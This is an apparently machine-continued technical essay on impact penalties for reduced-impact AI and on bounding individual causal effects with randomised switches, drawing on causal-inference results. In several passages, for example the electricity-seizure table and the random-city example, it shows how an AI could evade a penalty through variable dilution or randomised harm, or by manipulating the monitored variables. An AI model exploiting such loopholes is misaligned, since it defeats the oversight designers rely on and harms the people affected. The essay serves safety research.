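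Averages within subgroups can expose some of the cancellation. Suppose half the towns are upstream of the gates and half downstream, with all the spared towns upstream and all the newly flooded ones downstream. The average effect is then −20 percentage points upstream and +20 downstream, and no effects cancel within either group. If the designers instead compare north with south, and each region has 50 spared towns and 50 newly flooded ones, the average effect is 0 in both. The designers need a characteristic that predicts whether a town will be spared or newly flooded, and someone must have recorded it before the switch acted.

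The designers also need to be careful about how many characteristics they test. If the disciples did nothing and the designers tested 40 unrelated groupings, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87 per cent.

When an outcome has more than two values, designers can compare more than its mean. Suppose every town would have ten bad days without a disciple, but with one, half the towns would have five and half would have fifteen. The mean is ten in both branches, but the share of towns with more than twelve bad days rises from zero to a half. Designers can detect this change because the switch identifies the whole distribution of outcomes in each branch. An effect of zero on the share of towns above every threshold is therefore much stronger evidence than an effect of zero on the mean. It still doesn't rule out harm to particular towns.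 If half the towns have five bad days and half have fifteen in both branches, the disciples may have dirtied the clean rivers and cleaned the dirty ones, leaving the two distributions identical.

### Sorting worlds into cells

Armstrong's penalty has another problem because it compares distributions over whole worlds. A complete description of a world includes whether the disciple is running in it, so any completely described world has a probability of zero, or very nearly zero, in one of the two branches. The two distributions therefore barely overlap for any plan, even the most harmless.

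His solution is coarse-graining, which groups worlds into the same cell when they match on every variable in a chosen list. His 2012 list includes the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city, the price of circus tickets and the amount of pesticide used on strawberries. Armstrong and Levinstein add the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter, and think a superintelligent AI would require millions or billions of variables. A continuous variable such as air pressure has to be divided into ranges, so that nearby values fall in the same cell.

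Nobody has to measure these variables or define them perfectly. Designers could define the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange as the signals on a particular wire. If the exchange disappeared, the wire would carry silence or noise, which would still show up as a change. But the list must leave out anything too closely connected with X. For example, it can't include the AI's own electricity use, but it can include the whole county's if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

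Using a variety of variables is supposed to make it impossible for the AI to gain great power without disturbing some of them. Armstrong admitted that a disciple could in theory take over the cosmos without changing GDP much or, more plausibly, interfere with how the AI learns what GDP is. Armstrong and Levinstein see coarse-graining as a way to catch the AI before it starts making sweeping changes, because an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to any values it wanted.

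If V is the full list of values, their penalty is the largest change in the probability of any one cell, as in the comet example but without the condition on the message:

R = max over v of |P(V = v | X = 1) − P(V = v | X = 0)|.

They note that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they expect each added variable to make it harder for the AI to find a loophole. With this formula, however, adding variables can make R smaller.

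Suppose there are N cells, where N is even. If X = 0, the world is in one of the first N/2 cells, each equally likely. If X = 1, it is in one of the last N/2 cells, each equally likely. Every cell then has probability 2/N in one branch and 0 in the other, so R = 2/N. With a million cells, R is only two millionths, but anyone who saw which half the world was in would know for certain whether the AI had run.

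The total variation distance captures what R misses here. It is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, and an event may combine as many cells as we like. The event that V lies in the second half has probability 1 with the AI and 0 without it, so the total variation distance is 1. In general,

total variation distance = ½ × the sum over all cells of |P(V = v | X = 1) − P(V = v | X = 0)|.

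The sum is halved because the cells that gain probability gain exactly as much in total as the others lose. R can't exceed this distance, because a single cell is itself an event. Each of the N terms in the sum is at most R, so the distance can't exceed N × R/2. With a distance of 1, R must therefore be at least 2/N, and the example reaches that minimum.

The plan to seize the county's electricity shows what this does to an AI's choices. When V recorded only whether there was a blackout, R was 0.880 for the seizure and 0.001 for working from stock. Now add ten variables that neither plan affects, such as whether each of ten distant weather stations has an unusually warm month, and suppose that each is an independent fair coin toss. Every cell splits into 1,024 equal parts, and both penalties shrink by the same factor:

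| | R with blackouts only | U if μ = 10 | R with ten more variables | U if μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the clips from stock | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.000001 | 0.9900 |
| Seize the county's electricity first | 0.880 | −7.80 | 0.00086 | 0.9913 |

The AI now prefers the seizure because the designers added information about the weather. Multiplying μ by 1,024 would fix this example, but no single factor works for every plan. R would still be near 1 for a plan that made one exact combination of values almost certain, but tiny for a plan whose results were equally serious but more varied.

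Adding variables never lowers the total variation distance, which stays at 0.880 for the seizure, but it can raise the distance for harmless plans. If the list includes anything that reveals whether the AI ran, such as its own electricity meter, the distance is 1 for every plan. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work. Total variation distance is a natural candidate, but the designers would still have to choose the variables well.

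### Destroying one city in a thousand

Checking each variable separately would stop irrelevant weather from diluting a blackout, but it can miss a disaster whose target is chosen at random. Suppose an AI picks one of 1,000 cities at random and destroys it. Each city's chance of destruction rises from one in a million without the AI to about 0.001 with it. A penalty based on the largest change in any one city's risk would therefore be about 0.001, the same as for making paperclips from stock, even though the probability that some city is destroyed has risen from about 0.001 to 1.

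| Measure | Value when the AI destroys one random city |
|---|---|
| Largest change in one city's risk | about 0.001 |
| Cell-wise R, if V records only which cities survive | 0.999 |
| Cell-wise R, with ten unrelated coin tosses added to V | about 0.001 |
| Total variation distance, with or without the coin tosses | 0.999 |

The cell-wise penalty works when the list is short because "every city survives" is a single cell, and its probability falls almost to zero. The coin tosses split that cell into 1,024 cells. Total variation distance can still measure the whole change because it compares the probabilities of events, and "some city is destroyed" is one event however many cells it contains.

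This distinguishes the attack on a random city from Armstrong's hurricane. If the AI diverts a hurricane to an unknown town, one town suffers in either branch, so every event has the same probability in both and the distance is 0. The attack adds a disaster that would not otherwise have happened.

In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky similarly asks whether a penalty on foreseeable effects would allow an AI to release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. An AI that checked only each person's risk might well release it. If it also forecast the total number of deaths, the result would depend on how predictable that total is. Suppose that about 10,000 people in a region die each year, with a standard deviation of 100. A poison that killed 100 unknown people would shift the distribution of the total by one standard deviation, for a total variation distance of 0.38. A poison that killed ten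 would give only 0.04, because ordinary variation would hide most of the change, but the average number of deaths would still rise by ten. An average effect can therefore reveal harm that barely changes the total variation distance, so designers have reason to look at both.

### Importance, detectability and shape

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider penalties that don't compare cells. One of these, R, measures how important it is to know whether the AI ran. They take a large set of utility functions, meant to cover everything people might care about, and a large set of other facts about the world. R is the largest difference that X makes to the expected value of any of these functions, given any selection of the facts. A function that counts surviving cities would detect the random attack, because its expected value falls by about one city. But the choice of facts can undo the separate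 estimation. If the set of facts includes the 100 events that determine the hurricane, one selection contains them all. Given that selection, the sneeze determines the hurricane, and R is as large as for a perfect predictor.

Another approach treats impact as detectability. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London but left no surviving trace presumably had little impact on the present. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who examines random pieces of information about the world, say, fifty years after the AI was switched on. R is the share of that information the reasoner must examine before the evidence for or against the AI having run is expected to exceed ten to one. As defined, R is larger for an AI that leaves fewer traces, so designers would have to reverse it, for example by subtracting it from 1, before using it as a penalty.

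The most abstract proposal compares only the shapes of the two distributions, such as their variances and the number and height of their peaks. Without a powerful AI, the future could go many ways, whereas an AI pursuing a single goal would concentrate probability on a few outcomes. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an AI might produce a similar-looking distribution that still consists of worlds arranged to suit its goal. In the extreme case of the two halves of N cells, both distributions are flat over the same number of cells, so their shapes are identical even though no cell is possible in both branches.

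## Which individual effects stay unknown, and how narrowly can they be bounded?

The AI's effect on a single case depends on that case's outcomes both with and without the AI, and a random switch never shows both. The records therefore don't determine individual effects, but they do limit them to a range, which is sometimes narrow.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose that a fair coin decides whether the AI's output gets through, and that Y is 1 if a blackout follows and 0 if not. Let U stand for everything else that bears on the blackout, and suppose that U is also a fair coin, independent of X. Compare two models of what the AI does:

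- In the idle model, Y = U. The AI changes nothing.
- In the reversal model, Y = U if the switch erases the output, but Y = 1 − U if the output gets through. The AI prevents every blackout that was coming and causes one in every other run.

A record consists of X and Y, so there are four possible records. In the idle model, each has probability 1/4 because X and U are independent fair coins. In the reversal model, 1 − U is also a fair coin independent of X, so each record again has probability 1/4.

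This proves that the data do not identify the individual effects. The two models produce every set of records with the same probability, however many runs the designers make, so any method of analyzing the records has the same chance of giving a particular answer in both models. But the individual effect is 0 in every run of the idle model and either +1 or −1 in every run of the reversal model. Setting the switch by hand doesn't help, because a blackout follows half the time in both models, whichever setting the designers choose.

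The AI could also reverse only some runs. If it reversed a fifth of them, chosen independently of U, the records would again look the same.

The same problem arises without fair coins. In 2022, Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns Pearl's three levels of causal question. As *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains it, information that answers every question at one level is generally not enough to answer those at the level above. Given a model that answers questions about interventions, it is generally possible to find a second model that agrees with it on all of them but disagrees about counterfactuals. In the formal statement in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), the exceptions have measure zero, which means that a causal model picked at random has zero probability of being one.

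Exceptions exist, though, and a power grid could be one, since nobody picks its workings at random. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points to models without any randomness. If a blackout is certain with the AI and impossible without it, a trial shows the AI's effect in every run. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the data identify the share of cases a change harms exactly when, within every group of cases with the same recorded characteristics, at least one branch always has the same outcome. The AI that knew the comet's position met this condition, because the laser always hit when it received the AI's message. Every erased run in which the laser missed would have been a hit with the message, so the AI made the difference in exactly 90 per cent of runs.

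### One unknown number

Now suppose that incidents follow 3 per cent of the runs in which an AI's output gets through and 2 per cent of the runs in which the switch erases it. Let the trial be so large that chance plays no part in these figures. Each run belongs to one of four types, according to whether an incident would happen with the output and whether one would happen without it. If t is the share of runs with an incident either way, the totals determine all the other shares:

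| | Incident if erased | No incident if erased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident if let through | t | 3% − t | 3% |
| No incident if let through | 2% − t | 95% + t | 97% |
| Total | 2% | 98% | 100% |

No share can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 2 per cent, and every value in that range fits the records. The AI causes an incident in 3% − t of runs, which is between 1 and 3 per cent, and prevents one in 2% − t of runs, which is between 0 and 2 per cent. The first share is always one percentage point larger than the second, because that difference is the average effect.

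For any yes/no outcome, let p₁ be its probability with the output and p₀ its probability without. Then

share caused: from max(0, p₁ − p₀) to min(p₁, 1 − p₀),

share prevented: from max(0, p₀ − p₁) to min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, derive these limits from Fréchet's inequalities, which give the smallest and largest possible probability that two events occur together, given the probability of each. The limits are sharp, so narrowing them requires further data or assumptions.

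Both ranges have the same width, which is the smallest of the four numbers p₁, p₀, 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₀. Hidden effects can therefore be much more frequent when the outcome is common than when it is rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 towns, 300 flooded with the disciples and 300 without them, so the disciples may have caused anywhere from 0 to 300 floods and prevented the same number.

Kallus also shows that, for a yes/no outcome, the share harmed and the average effect together determine the average effect on the worst-affected cases. The AI causes an incident in between 1 and 3 per cent of runs, so the 5 per cent of runs that it harms most include all of these. Within that 5 per cent, the AI raises the probability of an incident by between 20 and 60 percentage points, compared with one point across all runs.

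### Did the AI cause this incident?

Once an incident has happened, investigators want to know whether it would have happened without the AI. Pearl defined two probabilities for questions of this kind:

probability of necessity = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1),

probability of sufficiency = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0).

The probability of necessity is the chance that, in a run where the output got through and an incident followed, erasing the output would have prevented the incident. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in a run where the switch erased the output and no incident followed, letting the output through would have caused one. Tian and Pearl (2013) derived sharp bounds for both in *Probabilities of Causation*.

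With a random switch, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency each equal the share of runs in which the AI causes an incident, divided by the share of runs to which the question applies. The necessity question applies to 3 per cent of runs, so the probability of necessity lies between 1/3 and 1. The sufficiency question applies to 98 per cent, so the probability of sufficiency lies between about 1.0 and 3.1 per cent. The AI may therefore cause every incident that follows its output and still cause none in about 97 of every 100 runs that would have had no incident without that output.

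Courts have had to decide similar questions about drugs and medical devices. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) reports that lawyers often read a probability of necessity of at least 50 per cent as "more probable than not". In litigation over silicone breast implants, a federal court in California required evidence that the implants had at least doubled the risk of disease. Doubling the risk is enough to reach 50 per cent, because the lower limit on the probability of necessity is 1 − p₀/p₁, but it isn't necessary. The AI in the example raises the risk of an incident by only half, so a claimant would fail the doubling test even if the AI had caused every incident that followed its output.

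Zhang and colleagues go further and give an example in which the treatment lowers the risk and still probably caused the outcome:

| | Rate with treatment | Rate without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the cases | 40% | 10% |
| Second half | 10% | 80% |
| All cases | 25% | 45% |

The bottom row alone is consistent with any probability of necessity from 0 to 1. But in the first half of the cases, the treatment must produce the outcome in at least 30 per cent. These are at least 15 per cent of all cases, and therefore at least 60 per cent of the 25 per cent in which the outcome follows the treatment. The outcome could be a flood, and the halves could be towns upstream and downstream of a gate. The AI would then cut flooding by almost half, yet if we picked a flood at random from those that occur while it runs, the AI would more likely than not have caused it.

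Calculating the limits within each group and then averaging them can narrow the overall range and never widens it. With many recorded characteristics, analysts need a statistical model of how the outcome depends on them, and the model may be wrong. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (Ji, Lei and Spector, 2026) presents a method whose limits remain valid in large samples even if the model is badly wrong, although a bad model makes them wider. The method requires knowing each case's probability of treatment, which the designers of a random switch know.

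### A penalty on distributions sets a minimum

The same reasoning shows what an impact penalty says about individual cases. Let V be the complete list of recorded variables, divided into cells as before, and let V(1) and V(0) be a case's cell with and without the AI's output. Write a for the probability of a cell with the output and b for its probability without. The total variation distance between the two distributions turns out to be the smallest possible share of cases whose cell the AI changes:

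- A case stays in a given cell only if it would be there in both branches. The share of cases that stay there is therefore at most min(a, b).
- The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, so min(a, b) = ½(a + b) − ½|a − b|.
- Adding over all cells, the first term gives 1 and the second gives the total variation distance. The share of unchanged cases is at most 1 minus this distance, so the share of changed cases is at least the distance.

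Some coupling always attains this minimum. In each cell, it leaves a share min(a, b) of the cases in place. It moves the remaining cases from cells that lose probability to cells that gain it, and these cases exactly match the gains.

For the largest possible share, the cases that stay in a cell must make up at least a + b − 1 of the total whenever that number is positive. Hence

largest share changed = 1 − the sum over all cells of max(a + b − 1, 0).

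At most one cell can contribute to the sum, because the probabilities across both branches add up to 2. Zhang and Richardson prove that some coupling attains this maximum too. If one cell contributes, the coupling pairs every case that is outside that cell in one branch with that cell in the other.

Applied to the two plans for making paperclips, with V recording only blackouts, the limits are:

| Plan | Blackout with the AI | Blackout without it | Smallest share changed | Largest share changed |
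|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the clips from stock | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| Seize the county's electricity first | 0.900 | 0.020 | 0.880 | 0.920 |

A large penalty is informative because an AI with a total variation distance of 0.88 must change at least 88 per cent of cases. A small penalty is much less informative because the true share may be far above the minimum. The modest plan may change 41 times as many cases as its penalty implies, in which case it prevents almost as many blackouts as it causes. Armstrong's cell-wise R also gives a minimum share of changed cases, but usually a weaker one, because it never exceeds the total variation distance.

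With the long lists of variables that Armstrong wanted, the upper limit excludes nothing. No exact combination of a million readings has a probability anywhere near one half, so the largest possible share of cases changed is 1 for every plan, however harmless. When the AI diverts the hurricane to an unknown town, the distance is 0, yet every case changes.

### Outcomes with more than two values

An AI can harm at most half the cases without changing the distribution of a yes/no outcome, but it can harm nearly all of them when the outcome can take many values. Suppose that, without disciples, ten towns would have 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 bad days a year. With disciples, each town has one more bad day than it would have had, except the town that would have had ten, which has one. Each number from 1 to 10 still occurs once, so the distribution is unchanged and the average effect is zero, yet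 nine of the ten towns are worse off. With a thousand towns and a thousand different values, 999 could be worse off.

Makarov and Rüschendorf independently found the general limits in 1982, in answer to a question that the mathematician Kolmogorov had raised. Their bounds apply to the share of cases whose individual effect is at most some number d. To derive the lower one, pick any value y. If Y(1) is at most y and Y(0) is at least y − d, the effect cannot exceed d. Two events must overlap by at least the sum of their probabilities minus 1, so

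P(effect ≤ d) ≥ P(Y(1) ≤ y) − P(Y(0) < y − d).

For the upper one, note that if Y(1) is greater than y and Y(0) is at most y − d, the effect must exceed d. This gives

P(effect ≤ d) ≤ 1 + P(Y(1) ≤ y) − P(Y(0) ≤ y − d).

Both statements hold for every y, so the analyst looks for the y that gives the highest lower limit and the y that gives the lowest upper limit.

Fan and Park introduced these bounds into causal inference in 2010. Their lower limit has "≤" where the inequality above has "<" in the last term. The difference doesn't matter for a continuous outcome, for which any exact value has probability zero, but it can matter for bad days, which come in whole numbers. Zhang and Richardson corrected the formula in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2025, first circulated in 2024). For the ten towns with d = 0, Fan and Park's formula gives a lower limit of 0 per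 cent on the share that get no worse. That would allow all ten to get worse, which is impossible because the total number of bad days stays the same. The corrected formula gives 10 per cent, and in the example exactly one town in ten gets no worse. Zhang and Richardson prove that the two versions of the upper limit always agree, so Fan and Park's upper limit needs no correction.

Their own example has an outcome with the values 0, 1 and 2. Let these be clean, poor and foul rivers. Without the AI, 30 per cent of rivers are clean, 20 per cent poor and 50 per cent foul. With it, the figures are 70, 10 and 20 per cent. The corrected bounds are:

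| Effect of the AI on a river | Share of rivers | Lower limit from Fan and Park's formula |
|---|---|---|
| From foul to clean | 20% to 50% | 0% |
| Better by at least one level | 40% to 70% | 20% |
| Worse by at least one level | 0% to 30% | |
| From clean to foul | 0% to 20% | |

The AI clearly improves rivers on average. The designers can be sure that it improves at least two in five, but they can't rule out that it spoils three in ten.

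This uncertainty disappears if one branch always has the same outcome. If every town would have ten bad days without a disciple, as in an earlier example, we can work out the individual effect on a town from its number of bad days with a disciple.

### Predicting the effect on one case

Designers may want to know what an AI will do to the next town rather than to a share of all towns. A 95 per cent prediction interval contains the individual effect in at least 95 per cent of cases. Because the records don't show how outcomes in the two branches pair up, Zhang and Richardson require the interval to provide this coverage for every pairing that fits the data.

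If a yes/no outcome has a probability between 5 and 95 per cent in both branches, the only valid interval runs from −1 to +1, which includes every possible effect. A larger trial doesn't shorten this interval.

If the outcome is rare, the interval can shrink to the single value 0. This happens when the two probabilities add up to 5 per cent or less, as the incident rates of 3 and 2 per cent do. Zhang and Richardson simulate a trial with 50,000 participants in which a treatment cures 3 per cent, harms 1 per cent and leaves the rest unaffected. The estimated average effect is 1.98 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.74 to 2.23, while the prediction interval for a participant is 0. The two results are compatible because an interval with 95 per cent coverage may leave out one case in twenty, and for rare disasters those are the cases that matter. Designers of an AI could likewise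 predict that it will make no difference to the next run, and be right at least 95 per cent of the time, even though the AI causes an incident in at least one run in a hundred.

The interval excludes 0 only if the average effect is at least 95 percentage points. Seizing the county's electricity raises the probability of a blackout by 88 points, so even its interval runs from 0 to 1. The designers can dismiss the possibility that the seizure will prevent a blackout, but not that it will make no difference.

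With numerical outcomes, the interval must cover the differences between the low extreme of each branch and the high extreme of the other. Suppose the 5th percentile is five bad days and the 95th is fifteen in both branches. Every valid interval must then include both −10 and +10.

Knowing more about a case can even widen its interval. In another of Zhang and Richardson's examples, 95 per cent of a group would have the outcome with the treatment and 5 per cent without it. The treatment therefore produces the outcome in at least 90 per cent of the group, so the 90 per cent interval for a member's effect is the single value 1. In a subgroup where the rates are 80 and 20 per cent, the interval runs from −1 to +1.

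### Novices in a biology laboratory

A trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much can remain unknown in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes it as the largest public randomised trial of whether language models help novices with dual-use laboratory biology, meaning skills that serve legitimate research but could also serve an attacker. Among its 153 participants, 5.2 per cent of those with a chatbot succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without one.

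On average, then, the chatbot did not help. But people concerned about misuse also want to know how many novices would succeed only with a chatbot. If we treat the two percentages as the true rates in the population, the bounds are:

| Type of novice | Smallest share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds only with the chatbot | 0% | 5.2% |
| Succeeds only without it | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| Succeeds either way | 0% | 5.2% |

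At one extreme, the chatbot enabled nobody and held back 1.4 per cent of novices. At the other, everyone who succeeded with it would have failed without it, and it held back 6.6 per cent. The second extreme is hard to believe, because a novice with steady hands and some talent for the work would probably succeed in either group, but that is a judgement about people, and the trial's success rates are not evidence for or against it. The probability of necessity for a success with the chatbot could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Since both success rates are slightly above 5 per cent, the 95 per cent prediction interval for the effect on a single novice also includes every possible value.

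Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. The published percentages match 4 successes among 77 people with a chatbot and 5 among 76 without, so one more success in the chatbot group would have made the rates almost equal. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 2.0 to 12.6 per cent with the chatbot and about 2.8 to 14.5 per cent without it. The share of novices who succeed only with the chatbot could therefore be as high as 12.6 per cent, and the share who succeed only without it could be anything from 0 to 14.5 per cent. These limits are slightly too cautious because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, an interval for the unknown share itself can be shorter than one that must cover its whole range of possible values. The true share cannot lie at both ends of that range at once. Using the shorter interval lowers the two upper limits to about 11 and 13 per cent.

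The lower limits are hard to estimate when the two branches have nearly the same rate, as they would with a successful reduced-impact AI. The formula takes the larger of zero and the difference in rates, so chance can push the estimate above zero but not below it, and on average the estimate is too high. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, point out that the standard bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data, fails in such cases, and they use a numerical method that still works. When the rates are clearly different, ordinary formulas work. With incident rates of 3 and 2 per cent, designers would need about 7,500 runs in each branch to estimate the lower limit of 1 per cent to within half a percentage point.

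Adding participants would reduce only the sampling error. If Hong and colleagues repeated their trial with a million novices and found the same two rates, the share who succeed only with a chatbot could still be anywhere from 0 to 5.2 per cent.

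## What further assumptions or access would reveal individual effects?

A trial does not reveal how Y(1) and Y(0) pair up within each case. Some assumptions fully determine the pairing, and extra records about the cases can narrow the possibilities. If the AI works in a software environment that its designers can restore to a saved state, they can observe both outcomes directly.

### If the AI never prevents an incident

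Monotonicity is the assumption that the AI's output can change outcomes in only one direction, the same one for every case. In the earlier example, incidents follow 3 per cent of the outputs that get through and 2 per cent of those that the switch erases. If the designers assume that the AI sometimes causes an incident but never prevents one, every run that would have an incident without the output would also have one with it. These runs account for 2 of the 3 per cent, so the AI causes incidents in the remaining 1 per cent of runs, which is the average effect. The probability of necessity is then exactly 1/3, whereas without the assumption it could be anything from 1/3 to 1.

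Assuming that the AI never prevents an incident gives the lowest estimate of harm that the records allow. For a given average effect, each incident that the AI prevents implies one more that it causes, so allowing for prevention would raise the estimate.

A trial refutes monotonicity if incidents are rarer with the output than without it, by more than chance would explain, either overall or in any group of cases that the designers defined before the switch acted. In the trial of novices in a biology laboratory, slightly fewer people succeeded with a chatbot than without one, but the trial was too small to show that the chatbot held anyone back.

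No trial can confirm monotonicity, the assumption that the AI never prevents an incident. An AI that causes incidents in 1 per cent of runs and prevents none can produce the same incident rates as one that causes them in 3 per cent and prevents them in 2 per cent.

Tian and Pearl give another test, which uses cases where no switch operates and people choose whether to run the AI. Each of these cases ends in either Y(1) or Y(0), so if the AI never prevents an incident, the incident rate must lie between 2 and 3 per cent. A rate of 1.5 per cent would refute monotonicity, unless these cases came from a different population from those in the trial. A rate inside the range is compatible with an AI that never prevents an incident and usually also with one that sometimes does.

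### If every case keeps its place in the order

For outcomes with many values, a common assumption is rank preservation, also called rank invariance. Under this assumption, a town that would have the third-cleanest river without a disciple would also have the third-cleanest with one. Designers can then match the two distributions rank by rank and calculate every individual effect. *Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects* (Lee, 2023) states that ranks need only be preserved within groups of cases that share the same recorded characteristics.

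The six towns from the first example show how badly this can go wrong:

| Town | Bad days without the AI | Bad days with it, if ranks hold | Inferred effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 7 | −1 | +7 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 9 | 10 | +1 | +1 |
| A | 10 | 12 | +2 | +2 |
| D | 11 | 13 | +2 | −4 |
| F | 13 | 15 | +2 | 0 |

(B and E tie without the AI, so their order is arbitrary.) The inferred effects have the correct average, +1, as they would under any pairing. But they have the wrong sign for Town C, which the AI would harm most, and for Town D, which it would help most.

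Callaway (2020), in *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data*, calls rank invariance a very strong assumption. In his study of workers who lost their jobs, it would mean that job loss never changed which of any two workers earned more.

The two distributions alone can never refute the assumption that towns keep their ranks, because some pairing always preserves ranks, but recorded characteristics of the towns can. If ranks hold, the dirtiest tenth of rivers must have the same mix of upstream and downstream towns in both branches, apart from chance. A different mix shows that some towns changed rank, though towns can also change rank without altering the mix.

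Callaway also mentions a weaker assumption, which only rules out a negative relation between the two outcomes. It narrows the possible range much more when outcomes are common. If blackouts follow half the runs in each branch, it lowers the maximum share of runs that could have caused one from 50 to 25 per cent. With incident rates of 3 and 2 per cent, it lowers that maximum only from 3 to 2.94 per cent.

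### Recording what predicts the effect

Background information can do without any assumption about the pairing. Recall the reversal model, in which the AI prevents every blackout that was coming and causes one in every other run. Suppose now that the blackouts without the AI occur on hot days, that half of all days are hot, and that somebody recorded the temperature before the switch acted:

| Day | Blackouts with the output | Blackouts without it | What the AI does |
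|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 0% | 100% | always prevents a blackout |
| Cool | 100% | 0% | always causes one |
| All days | 50% | 50% | unknown |

The bottom row is consistent with the AI having caused blackouts on anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent of days. If the designers also know the temperature, they know the effect on each day.

A less reliable predictor still helps. If the forecast is right only nine times in ten, then on days when a blackout is forecast, blackouts follow 10 per cent of the outputs let through and 90 per cent of those erased. On the other days, these figures are reversed. Averaging the limits for the two groups of days puts the share of outputs that cause a blackout between 40 and 50 per cent. Designers who worry about hidden reversals therefore have a reason to record a good forecast of each outcome before the coin toss.

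They can also assume monotonicity within each group. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (2012) shows that this assumption identifies the share caused in a group as the difference between the group's two rates. The direction of the effect can differ between groups. In the earlier flood example, the disciples lowered the flood rate by 20 percentage points upstream of the gates and raised it by 20 points downstream. If they never flooded an upstream town or spared a downstream one, they flooded exactly 100 of the 1,000 towns and spared exactly 100.

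### Observing the same case again

A case's own past is often the best predictor. Callaway uses it to study earnings after job losses in the Great Recession. He observed each displaced worker's earnings afterwards and also in earlier years, before the loss. Nobody randomised the job losses, so he had to assume that the relation between a worker's earnings in successive years, had nobody lost a job, stayed stable over time. On average, displacement lowered earnings in 2011 by 34 per cent. Past earnings narrowed the limits on how individual workers fared:

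| | Without past earnings | With past earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the 10th percentile of effects | 26% to 96% | 46% to 89% |
| Workers who earned more than they would have without the job loss | 0% to 81% | at least 10% |

Designers with a random switch don't need Callaway's stability assumption. They can learn from the undone towns how this year's bad days depend on last year's when no disciple is at work, and exchangeability means the same relation holds for the other towns. If every undone town had exactly as many bad days as last year, the designers would know Y(0) for every town with a disciple. The more the rivers vary from year to year, the less last year's count narrows the range of possible values for Y(0).

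Tossing a fresh coin each month in Town A gives the average effect on that town over many months, which a single run cannot provide. This works only if one month's output doesn't affect later months, and the effect in any particular month stays unknown.

### Choices made when no switch operates

People who choose whether to run the AI may know things that nobody recorded. Suppose that blackouts follow half the runs in each branch of the trial, but that there are none when the operators choose freely. The designers can then work out the following:

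- Half of all runs would have a blackout with the output. Since none occurred, the operators must have kept the AI off in all of these runs, and there was no blackout without it. The AI would therefore cause a blackout in half of all runs.
- By the same reasoning, the operators must have run the AI in every case that would have had a blackout without it. The AI would therefore prevent a blackout in the other half.

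The designers learn this without knowing what the operators were looking at. In general, let f be the incident rate under free choice. The lower limit that Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, restate from Tian and Pearl is

share caused ≥ max(0, p₁ − p₀, p₁ − f, f − p₀).

If p₁ = 3 per cent, p₀ = 2 per cent and f = 1.5 per cent, the AI would cause incidents in at least 1.5 per cent of runs and so prevent them in at least 0.5 per cent. If the operators' choices were independent of the potential outcomes, f would lie between p₀ and p₁ and the range would not change.

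The same calculation applies when an AI decides for itself whether to act. It may be unreliable, though, because trial cases and free-choice cases may differ. To avoid this problem, the designers can ask for each operator's choice, or the AI's, before tossing the coin, and then toss it whatever the answer. The stated choice becomes one more recorded characteristic, but it helps only to the extent that it matches what the operator or AI would actually do.

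### Partial causal diagrams

A causal diagram uses arrows to show which variables affect which others. Earlier methods for narrowing the bounds typically needed the complete diagram, but Xie and Li use whatever part of it is known. They treat the probability of each combination of potential outcomes as an unknown number, write the data and assumptions as constraints on these numbers, and compute the smallest and largest share caused that the constraints allow. The data can come from several sources. For example, one data set might divide towns by position on the river and another by the age of their sewage plant, even if no data set contains both. The characteristics used to divide the towns must not be effects of the AI's output.

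Knowing that a causal path is absent can greatly narrow the range of possible individual effects. Suppose that rivers fail their test in half of all towns in either branch, so that the disciples might have spoiled up to half the rivers. Engineers know that a disciple can affect the river only by getting a drain opened, and in the trial, drains were open in 3 per cent of towns with the output and 1 per cent without it. The disciples therefore changed the state of the drain, and hence the river, in at most 4 per cent of towns. Since the average effect is zero, they spoiled at most 2 per cent of rivers and cleaned at most the same share.

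The result depends entirely on the assumption that the switch affects the rivers only through the drains. The designers could test this by setting the drains by hand and checking whether the switch still affected the rivers. A difference would reveal another route, but finding no difference on average wouldn't rule one out, because effects along it could cancel. Xie and Li's method for mediators, such as the drains, also assumes that once we know a case's recorded characteristics and the mediator's value in one branch, the mediator's value in the other branch tells us nothing more about the outcome in the first branch. No trial can check this directly, because we can observe only one branch of each case.

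### Replaying a run from a saved state

In a software environment, designers can often avoid the problem. They save the environment's complete state, let the AI's output through, and record what happens. They then restore the saved state, erase the output, and rerun the environment with the same random numbers. This gives Y(1) and Y(0) for the same case, and their difference is the individual effect.

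A single replay can distinguish the two models that no trial could tell apart, because both runs end the same way if the AI does nothing and differently if it reverses every blackout. If it reverses a fifth of them, about twenty in a hundred replays will end differently from the original run. If the second run used fresh random numbers, the designers would have two separate draws, and repeating them would give only the distribution of outcomes in each branch.

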